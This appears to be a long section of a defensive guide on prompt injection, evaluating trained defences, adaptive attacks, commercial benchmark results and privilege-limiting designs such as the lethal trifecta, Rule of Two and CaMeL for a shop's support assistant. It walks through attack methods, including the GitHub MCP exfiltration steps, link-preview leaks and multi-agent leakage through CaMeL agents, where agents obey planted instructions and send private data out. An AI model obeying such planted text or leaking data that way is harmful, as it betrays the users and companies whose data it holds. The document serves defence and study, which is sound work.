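Suppose a member of staff tells the assistant to carry out every request in a ticket, and the sender has requested a replacement kettle and a change to the account's delivery address. The address change may be genuine, or the sender may be trying to steal the kettle. During training, RAISED has a clean copy of every document, which shows which words the attacker added. The ticket has no clean copy, and both requests come from the same sender. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues exclude cases like this from what Meta-SecAlign protects against, because the model itself has to decide which parts of its input to follow. The correct decision depends on whether the sender owns the account, which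 the assistant can't determine from the ticket's wording.

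## How well does that training hold up under attack?

Defensive fine-tuning stops most attacks written without the defence in mind, but far fewer of those written to beat it. Independent researchers have found attacks that succeed more than half the time against StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. The best commercial models of late 2026 resist known attacks much better, but in Anthropic's own tests of its recent models, one attacker succeeded in nearly every coding scenario.

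### Average attacks and best attacks

A static test measures an average. If a tester tries m fixed attacks, and s(a) is the chance that attack a works, the test estimates

static rate = (1/m) · Σ s(a_i)

An adaptive attacker keeps changing the text and uses the best version found:

adaptive rate = max s(a), over every text a that the attacker can find

Suppose the company's assistant always follows two of 1,000 known injections and never follows the rest, so its static attack success rate is 0.2%. An attacker who finds one of those two, or a new injection that also works, can send it repeatedly and succeed nearly every time.

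Defensive fine-tuning can widen this gap, because the training examples and the static test often contain the same kinds of attack. A model can score well by learning what those attacks look like. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that defences reporting near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They point out that image classifiers had the same problem earlier, when researchers published defences and others broke them with variants of known methods.

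How well an attacker can adapt depends on what they have access to.

| The attacker has | What this allows | When the company would face it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Calculating which changes to a text bring the model closer to obeying it | It uses an open model that anyone can download |
| The model's outputs | Trying a text, seeing the result and revising it, which is easier if the service also reveals probabilities | Attackers can chat with the assistant or rent the same model |
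| Neither | Sending a text that worked on some other model | An outsider plants a ticket for staff to retrieve and never sees the reply |

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if a cluster of chips could overcome it in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for claims that a model is secure, but a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will succeed in attacking it, since few of them would rent a cluster to get a free product.

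### More varied attacks on StruQ and SecAlign

The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign mostly used injections that told the model to print one word. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) downloaded the defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct and tried injections that asked for a different task altogether. They used seven language tasks, such as detecting spam and correcting grammar, and a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

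The table gives scores from 0 to 1. Without an attack, the score measures how well the model did the user's task. With an attack, it measures how well the model did the attacker's task, so lower is better.

| Test | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, no attack | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Exam questions, no attack | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Language tasks, handwritten attack | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
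| Exam questions, handwritten attack | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Language tasks, GCG | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Exam questions, GCG | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Language tasks, GCG adapted to the defence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Exam questions, GCG adapted to the defence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

GCG, the automated search that needs the model's weights, did far better here than in SecAlign's own tests of this model, and adapting it raised the scores further. Both defences delete their reserved markers from untrusted text, so Jia and colleagues structured the injection with ordinary tokens that the model represents similarly to those markers. Computing limits restricted the GCG tests to 50 examples for the language tasks and 25 for the exam questions, so the figures are rough.

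Jia and colleagues also say that the handwritten attack still had some effect, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. On a four-option question, a model that ignores the injection but gets its own question wrong will sometimes pick the attacker's answer by chance. SecAlign's model was right 34% of the time, so if its wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three options, it would match the attacker's answer about 22% of the time (0.66 ÷ 3), which is more than the 0.14 in the table. Both defences therefore held up fairly well against handwritten attacks.

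The loss of usefulness is harder to explain away. SecAlign's developers had found almost no loss, but they measured it by comparing each model's answers with those of an older, weaker model. Two models can beat a weaker one equally often even when one of them is better than the other. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended one, a judge preferred StruQ's answers 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%, where 50% would mean no difference. The fall from 0.45 to 0.34 on the exam questions removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing, which would score about 0.25.

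This loss may not be inherent in the method. Meta-SecAlign, which trains a larger model on its own replies, reported much smaller losses. But a company that downloads any defended model should compare it with the undefended version on its own customers' questions.

Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on its instruction hierarchy. The model remained useful, but the handwritten attack scored 0.68 on the language tasks and 0.75 on the exam questions. If the test put the instruction and the document in the same message, though, the hierarchy did not rank one above the other.

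### An attack that uses the weights

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) investigated why GCG had mostly failed against SecAlign. GCG uses the model's internal calculations to guess which token swaps will help. They found that these guesses helped little, because an unguided search made almost as much progress. Filling 25 positions from about 100,000 possible tokens gives 10^125 sequences, and a poorly guided search can try almost none of them. GCG's low success rates against SecAlign were therefore partly due to its weak search, not just to the strength of the defence.

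Pandya and colleagues' program instead searched for text that directed the model's attention to the injected instruction and away from everything else. In SecAlign's own evaluation, where optimised attacks had rarely worked, this attack succeeded 75% of the time against the defended Mistral model and 57% against the defended Llama 3.

They also let the attacker add more text. The original tests allowed 20 optimised tokens, and these attacks used up to 25. When they tried limits of 20 to 35 tokens, the success rate generally rose with the limit, reaching 80%, and GCG also broke the defences more often. A support ticket has room for far more than 35 tokens, so a success rate measured with a limit of 20 depends on a restriction that a real attacker wouldn't face.

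In another respect, the test was much too generous to the attacker. It assumed that the attacker knew everything in the context window as well as the model's weights. To do the same to the company's assistant, a customer would need to know the developer's instructions, the question an employee would ask, and every wiki passage the search would retrieve. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. Their results disprove the claim that SecAlign resists optimised attacks in general, but they don't show how often an outsider would beat it.

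### Attacks that need only text

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, with methods that don't require the attacker to calculate anything from the model's weights. One method trains a language model to propose attacks by rewarding it for those that do well. Another has a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attacks.

The first method beat StruQ in every case tested. The second succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks. Fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against the same defence on the same tasks.

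Many of the successful texts imitated messages from the system, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a model infers a text's role partly from its style. The success of these texts also suggests a gap in the training data. StruQ and SecAlign build their injections from ordinary instructions, so the data contains few examples of an attacker who writes like the developer.

People did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The search broke 69% of a selected set of scenarios and defences, while the participants together broke all of them despite having limited information about the target.

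Nasr and colleagues conclude that these defences offer "no meaningful security against adaptive attacks". This is fair if the claim is kept to adaptive attacks. The 96% is the success rate at the end of a search, so it doesn't mean that 96% of first attempts would work. The search also needs feedback, and an outsider who plants a ticket but never sees the assistant's reply can't tell which version came closest to working. That protection disappears if the company uses a publicly released model such as Meta-SecAlign.

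There is also some reason to think better training could help. In research on image classifiers, training on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones, but generating fresh attacks against the model throughout training made it robust, at least to the kinds of attack used. Google partly followed this approach when it trained Gemini on attacks that an automated system had refined against the model.

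### How commercial models do now

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, worked with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies to turn the results into a benchmark. It contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. A successful attack makes an agent do something harmful, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

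Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Claude's lead probably doesn't come from prompt-injection filters, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without theirs, while the other models may have had extra safeguards. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and the models could be weaker against new ones.

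The rate also depends on what the agent is doing. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and none when it used other tools. The company's assistant, which reads documents supplied by software, is closest to the last group. It might be easier to attack if the company had it click through the order system as staff do.

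The figures above don't necessarily apply to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's successor to Fable 5.1, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Google has also since released Gemini 4. The security company PromptArmor tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. It describes this test, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on a version called Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon resists most published attacks, but not all. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, though a single working attack would be enough to show that the model isn't immune.

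### The same model against a better attacker

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and training. It gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In 2026, Gray Swan built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' private reasoning switched on. "Probes" are Anthropic's filters, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

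| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9% when a stronger attacker was used on the same model and tasks. This attacker beat both Opus 5 and Fable 5 most of the time, although someone who had seen only the earlier figure would have thought Opus 5 clearly safer.

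Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test because Gray Swan optimised it on the same scenarios it was tested on, whereas a real attacker seldom knows the target's exact set-up and risks discovery with each attempt. Both points are reasonable, but a popular coding assistant has thousands of customers with similar set-ups, and an attacker can become a customer and practise on their own account.

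Most of the replies in Fable 5.1's results came from an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests sent Opus 4.8 about 64% of the stronger attacker's requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The classifiers, which were meant to prevent one kind of misuse, therefore made the product easier to hijack.

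Fable 5.1 resisted 2,826 attacks in a row, a much better record than Opus 5's, and better training is a plausible explanation. The result doesn't quite show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier decided which requests it answered, and those passed to the older model may have contained the more effective attacks. Gray Swan had also trained the earlier attacker against older Claude models, which could make it less effective on newer ones.

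A model can also improve in one setting and get worse in another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that it got worse at resisting instructions in text that staff paste in. This is probably because pasted text arrives in the user's message, where models are trained to follow instructions. It is therefore safer for staff at the company to let the assistant retrieve a suspicious ticket through its proper channel than to copy it into the chat.

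Cheaper models are also getting better at resisting injection. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work, has improved. This matters because a kettle shop is more likely to use this kind of model than the most expensive one. Sonnet 5's results above also suggest that a larger or newer model isn't always harder to inject.

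### What comes from training and what comes from filters

The effect of defensive fine-tuning is harder to measure than that of a filter, which a developer can switch off. Commercial models that differ in their defensive fine-tuning also differ in size, data and general ability. The clearest evidence on training alone comes from research models such as Meta-SecAlign, where researchers have also tested an otherwise identical model without that training.

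Even so, the figures for the bare model give some idea. Anthropic published results for an earlier generation of models browsing the web, with an adaptive attacker that got 100 attempts per environment:

| Model | Model only | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

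Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 cut the rate by about two-fifths, while adding the improved safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 cut it by more than four-fifths. In this test, the safeguards reduced the rate more than the change of model did, so much of the fall from 13.8% to 1.4% cannot be attributed to better training.

More recent browser tests show a similar pattern. Without safeguards, 6.04% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1. Adding probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions reduced those rates to 0.09% and 0%. When the models operated a computer through its screen, the probes made no difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate was already only 0.07%.

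Whether the model reasons before acting can matter as much as training or filters. In those computer tests, without probes, 0.18% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded with reasoning on and 3.57% with it off. A company that switches reasoning off to save money should repeat its injection tests.

Most filters are themselves trained models, so they share the same basic weakness. Nasr and colleagues got past three commercial or openly available detectors more than 90% of the time, and a fourth 71% of the time, when the attacker could see how the detector had rated each attempt. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. A filter that performs very well at first may therefore do less well once attackers have had a chance to practise against it.

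A filter can also block too much. Jia and colleagues found that PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, caught every handwritten attack in their language tasks but also flagged 89% of the harmless texts. At that rate, the company's assistant could read only about one in nine genuine tickets.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

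P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 1%, this gives an attacker about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. A persistent attacker can therefore be almost certain to succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work.

Real attempts are not independent, and the published tests show how much this can change the result. The next table compares how many scenarios the attacker broke with how many the measured rate per attempt would imply if attempts were independent. All rates are without probes, and the coding rows use the earlier attacker.

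| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Expected if independent | Actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 18 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5, using a computer | 2.50% | 200 | 14 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, browsing | 2.64% | 10 | 26 of 110 | 10 of 110 |

The formula predicts too many broken scenarios each time, because some tasks are easy to hijack and others resist every attempt. In an extreme case, attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate is then 1%, but the attacker breaks only one scenario, whether they try each one once or a thousand times.

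VentureBeat reports another example from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts had succeeded independently at the single-attempt rate, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attempt against the same model succeeded.

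Because successful attacks cluster in certain tasks, one attempt may be enough against a weakly protected task, even though persistence helps less against a well-protected one. The company can't tell from an average success rate which kind of task its assistant has. An attacker who learns from failure also does better on later attempts than on the first.

When an attacker plants an instruction in a document that the system retrieves, other users' ordinary questions supply the repeated attempts. In the earlier example of a false ticket about refunds, 2,000 customers asked questions in a month, and the system retrieved the ticket for 30% of the questions. If that ticket contained an instruction that the model followed only 0.1% of the time, the chance that it worked at least once in those 600 retrievals would be 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%, if the retrievals were independent. The attacker would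 have acted only once, so limiting how many messages each customer may send wouldn't help.

### What a low rate is worth

A large reduction is worth most when failed attacks can expose the attacker. Suppose the company detects and blocks an attacker after each failed attempt with probability d. If p and d stay the same throughout, the attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

P = p / (p + (1 − p) · d)

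If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success and a d = 5% chance of detection, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being caught. If better training cuts p to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 2%. The attacker would then need an average of a thousand attempts per success instead of a hundred, and would probably be caught first. Many would choose an easier target. Training that does not deter determined experts can therefore still prevent most of the attacks a small business would face.

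The calculation fails if the attacker can practise unobserved, for example on an open model or through a private account on the same service. In that case, d is close to zero until the attacker has a text that works.

The true success rate of attacks can also be above zero when the measured rate is zero. With the full safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios with 10 attempts each. If all 1,100 attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, a true rate of up to about 0.27% would still be reasonably consistent with that result. Attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count only the 110 scenarios, which raises the limit to about 2.7%. Neither limit covers kinds of attack the testers didn't think of, and the attacks in this test were developed against an older model.

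The company can reasonably use such figures to choose between models if they come from the same test, with the same safeguards and number of attempts. It can't use them to predict the rate for its own assistant, which reads different documents and does different work. The measured rate could also change as soon as somebody builds a better attacker.

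## How do the model's privileges change the answer?

The risk from prompt injection depends on how likely an injection is to work and how much damage the model can then do. Retrieval and fine-tuning mainly change the likelihood, while the damage depends largely on the model's privileges, meaning what its software may read, change or send, and on whose authority. A company that makes its assistant much harder to inject can still end up with more risk if it also gives the assistant more privileges.

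### Likelihood and damage

For one planted document,

expected loss = p × D

where p is the chance that the injection works and D is the damage if it does. Suppose the company's assistant can only answer questions. A planted ticket misleads it 20% of the time, and each success costs about $50 in staff time and goodwill, so the expected loss is 0.20 × $50 = $10 per planted ticket.

The company then moves to a model with defensive fine-tuning, which cuts the success rate to 1%. It therefore lets the assistant look up any customer and send email, so a successful injection could now cost $50,000. The expected loss per planted ticket becomes 0.01 × $50,000 = $500, which is 50 times as much as before, even though injections succeed one-twentieth as often.

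To bring the loss back to $10, the company would need a success rate of 0.02%, or one in 5,000. It would struggle to confirm that rate by testing, because even 1,100 failed injection attempts in a row are consistent with a rate more than ten times higher. Cutting D is often easier. If the software lets the assistant see only the records of the customer whose ticket it is answering, a successful injection might cost $100, and the expected loss at 1% would be $1.

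The average also doesn't capture all of the danger. Attackers will probably plant more tickets when there is more to steal. Three a year at $10 each cost $30, while thirty a year at $500 each cost $15,000. A small shop that could absorb many $50 losses might not survive a single $50,000 loss, so it could reasonably refuse the risk even if email saved it more than $15,000 a year.

*OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from the security training company HackerDNA, similarly explains that excessive agency ranks higher in OWASP's 2026 list because the limits on what a model can do determine whether an injection is an inconvenience or a security incident.

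### Four levels of privilege

At the lowest privilege level, the assistant answers from the shop's published pages and can only reply. A customer who injects it can get a false or silly answer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the "screenshot attack", in which a customer coaxes a chatbot into saying something that embarrasses the company. Retrieval from reviewed pages keeps ordinary answers accurate and prevents outsiders from planting text in the retrieved material. Training on an instruction hierarchy makes it harder for customers to override the developer's instructions. A kettle shop can tolerate the remaining risk even if its model is fairly easy to inject, but a pharmacy may not be able to, because a wrong answer about a dose could hurt someone.

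At the next level, the model can also read private files, such as the internal wiki and customers' orders. Retrieval protects most usefully here, because the software can keep internal pages out of customers' searches. Staff searches still mix those pages with tickets, so a planted ticket can distort an answer to staff, though defensive fine-tuning makes this less common. To steal data, an attacker also needs a way to send it out, such as the image address used in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The company can accept the risk at this level if its software filters searches by user and stops the chat window from loading outside addresses. Without those limits, even a model that resists 99% of attacks would protect the customer database poorly.

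At the third level, the assistant can send messages outside the company. Retrieval now puts a stranger's text and private text in the same context, and the assistant can send either to anyone. The software can limit the assistant to writing only to the email address on the ticket's account. This keeps data from going to a third party, but the customer who wrote the ticket may be the attacker and would still receive it. The software must therefore also limit the assistant to reading that customer's own records. With both limits in place, defensive fine-tuning mostly prevents rude or misleading emails, and the remaining risk is tolerable, but the risk is not tolerable if the assistant can read everything and write to anyone.

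At the highest privilege level, the assistant can change records. It might issue refunds, update delivery addresses or delete accounts, so an attacker can profit without any data leaving the company. Retrieval can supply the refund rules, and defensive fine-tuning makes the assistant less likely to obey a planted instruction to pay out, but neither can establish whether a product arrived broken. The tolerable risk depends on the size of the change and whether staff can reverse it. If ordinary code caps refunds at $25 each and $500 a day, the company can lose at most $500 a day through refunds, even if every injection works. No similar cap can limit the damage from deleting the customer database, so the assistant should not have permission to do that.

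### A stranger's text with a user's permissions

OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection includes an example that closely fits the company's tickets. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, quotes it in English. An attacker puts text in a "low-privilege but trusted channel", such as an issue tracker, a feedback form or a support ticket. A user's model then reads the text and acts with the user's higher permissions, for example by copying out private code or database contents, which the attacker could not have done directly. Staff tend to trust such a channel because it belongs to their own systems, although almost anyone can write to it.

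OWASP's example cites the security company Invariant Labs, which demonstrated the attack on GitHub, a service where programmers store code in "repositories". As Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes it, the attack works like this:

1. A user has a public repository, where anyone can report a problem by filing an "issue", and several private ones. The user has connected the Claude Desktop assistant to the account through GitHub's MCP server, a program that lets a model use GitHub's functions.
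2. The attacker files an issue containing planted instructions in the public repository.
3. The user asks the assistant to look at the open issues there.
4. The assistant reads the planted issue, opens the private repositories, and copies what it finds into a proposed change to the public one, where the attacker can read it.

Invariant Labs used a test account to try prompt injections on an assistant. The assistant published the names of private projects, along with the user's salary and plan to move to South America. It ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model with extensive safety training. Invariant Labs calls the injections relatively simple.

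This was a single demonstration with no success rate, by a company that sells protection against such attacks. Newer models would probably resist the attack more often. But it didn't depend on a bug. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server could reach the private data because it works on the user's account. Invariant Labs says GitHub therefore couldn't fix this by patching the server.

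Its proposed fix is a rule in ordinary code. Once the assistant has used one repository, the software blocks calls to any other until the user starts a new session. Under this rule, the assistant could not have opened the private repositories after reading the public issue, even if the attacker had completely fooled it. The company could similarly limit each session to one customer's records.

One drawback of this rule is that the assistant can't copy a fix from one project to another. The rule also covers only the tools on its list, so the attack might still work if the assistant could read private code through another program or had saved parts of that code in memory.

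### Three rules for limiting privileges

The NCSC's David C recommends a more general rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The company wouldn't let a stranger use its refund tool, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't have that tool either. For a context window holding several texts, a strict version of the rule is

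allowed actions = U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ A_n

where U is what the user may do, A_i is what the author of the i-th text may do, and ∩ keeps only the actions on both lists. When a member of staff asks about a ticket, the assistant could look up that customer's own order, since staff and customer may both see it. It couldn't open the internal wiki. The rule would have stopped the GitHub attack, because whoever filed the issue had no right to read the private repositories.

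The strict version also forbids some ordinary work. A manager may want a summary of the week's complaints, but the assistant couldn't read two customers' tickets together, because neither customer is allowed to read the other's. If the assistant reads an internal page and then opens a ticket, taking away its search tool doesn't remove the page from its context window, so the software also has to block every way the assistant could send out the page's contents. The rule also requires the software to know who wrote each text. If an employee pastes a customer's message into the wiki, the software treats the employee as its author and gives it an employee's privileges.

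Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a check that needs less bookkeeping. An attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of these blocks this route to theft. According to HackerDNA, OWASP's 2026 edition cites this as a pre-deployment check. Willison prefers it to buying a filter, and says that in web security, catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade", which is fair when an attacker can easily try again.

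The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant could pass that check and still do serious damage, because a planted ticket could make it delete an order without sending any data outside.

Developers can also miss one of the three elements. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied agents that automatically fetch a preview of any web address in a conversation. They planted instructions in a page's title, description and other text, and the user asked only for a summary. The agent sent secret data to the attacker's server in about 89% of 480 runs with a small open model. In 95% of the successful attacks, checks on the agent's final answer failed to detect the attack because the answer was a normal summary.

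The test made things easy for the attacker by using a small model and placing the secrets directly in its context window, so it is a poor guide to how often such an attack would succeed against a good commercial model. It does show that a request for a web page can leak data, even if the developer intended it only for reading. Lan and colleagues found that defences in the prompt gave limited protection and that a list of permitted web domains was considerably more effective.

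Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover changes as well as theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted text, access private data and send messages should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. An assistant that answers tickets from private records and sends email does all three. The company could remove its access to the private records or require approval before each message. It could also block the tickets, but that would defeat the assistant's purpose.

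An agent with only two of the rule's properties can still cause harm. If it reads strangers' text and can post on the shop's public page, a planted instruction could make it post abuse. The label "Safe", which a diagram of the rule described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives to every pair of properties, is therefore too strong. Meta is more careful in its text, where it writes that the rule aims to prevent the worst outcomes and doesn't cover lesser ones such as misinformation.

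Counting the three properties separately for each session can also miss an attack that spans sessions. In one session, the assistant might read tickets and private records and save a note. In the next, it might read the note, which now looks like the company's own data, and send an email. Neither session appears to have all three properties, but an instruction planted in a ticket could reach the email through the note.

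The table tests the rules on five cases. It assumes that the company applies each rule strictly.

| Case | Privilege-dropping | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket makes the assistant email an internal page to a stranger | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it, unless a person approves it |
| A ticket makes the assistant delete another customer's order | Prevents it | Doesn't cover it | Prevents it, unless a person approves it |
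| A message makes an assistant with no private data post abuse on the shop's page | Prevents it, if the writer couldn't post there | Doesn't cover it | Allows it, unless the page counts as a sensitive system |
| An employee copies a planted instruction into the wiki | Works only if the software tracks the original author | Works only if the company treats the wiki as untrusted | Works only if the company treats the wiki as untrusted |
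| A ticket misleads staff about the returns limit | No effect | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it |

### CaMeL: making the plan before reading

Some systems enforce such limits while still letting an agent work with untrusted text. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" idea, in which one model plans and another, with no tools, reads the untrusted text.

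Suppose a member of staff asks the assistant to email the customer behind ticket 4172 the repair guide for their kettle. CaMeL would handle the request in roughly these steps:

1. A "privileged" model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
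3. When the program needs something from the ticket, the interpreter gives the ticket to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores that model's answer in a variable, and the privileged model never sees it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and tracks which values depend on which others.
5. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies. If there is a problem, it can block the call or ask the user to confirm it, according to TechSpot.

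In simplified form, the program might be:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4172)
kettle = ask_quarantined("Which kettle is this about?", ticket)
guide  = search_documents(kettle)
send_email(customer_of(4172), guide)
```

If the ticket contains an instruction to email the whole customer list, nothing happens, because the program has no line that does so. But the attacker can still influence the value of `kettle`. For example, the quarantined model might return the title of an internal price list instead of a kettle's name. The third line would then find the price list, and the fourth would email it to the attacker.

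The tags are meant to prevent this. The price list is tagged as readable only by staff, and the customer isn't on the staff list, so the interpreter blocks the email. The tags are needed because fixing the plan in advance protects the sequence of actions but not the data that passes through it. A company that set up the two models but wrote no policies would still be open to the price-list attack.

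*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical proof of a guarantee for systems of this type. In simplified notation,

T(u, d) = T(u, d′)

Here u is the trusted request, d and d′ are any two versions of the untrusted data, and T is everything the system marks as trusted. No change to a ticket can therefore change a value labelled as trusted. The proof holds however poorly the quarantined model resists injection, but it requires correct labels. If a company labelled its whole wiki as trusted, it would lose the guarantee for any customer's text that somebody had pasted there.

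Defensive fine-tuning does not provide that guarantee. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

### What CaMeL costs and where it fails

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, summarise CaMeL's results on the AgentDojo set of agent tasks. CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting, repeating the user's request or limiting the available tools. It completed somewhat fewer tasks than an undefended agent, a reduction they call comparatively modest.

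How much usefulness isolation sacrifices varies a great deal with the task. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), agents built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B read web pages containing instructions to leak a secret. CaMeL-style isolation stopped all 210 attacks, including some reworded to look harmless, while SecAlign's training left agents open to such rewording. With isolation, 9 of 10 summaries of clean pages still named the important people and things. The test suited CaMeL, though, because the plan for summarising a page doesn't depend on the page's content. *The Framing Gap* notes that CaMeL's own evaluation found much larger losses on tasks where the plan does depend on the content.

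Resetting a password on a page that requires an emailed code is one such task. The privileged model writes its program without access to the page, so the program will fetch the code only if the model predicted that the page would require one. RAISED reduces this problem in models with defensive fine-tuning, but in CaMeL the problem follows from the design.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which compared them on AgentDojo. One reason is that CaMeL writes whole programs, which are usually longer than an ordinary tool call.

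Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way to attack a group of CaMeL agents. Their example has a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2. A user asks the group to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contains a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinator both handle the planted text as untrusted data, and neither changes its plan. But the coordinator then asks the notification agent to send the summary, and includes the summary in the request. The notification agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model reads the planted text as part of a trusted request. It adds a line to its program that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

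The agents leaked the data as a group even though each one followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers had set no policies on what the tools could send, and a rule against emailing applicants' details outside the company could have blocked the final step. But the notification agent would have had little basis for applying that rule unless tags were preserved when data passed between agents.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. They tested it on a new version of AgentDojo for groups of agents:

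| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

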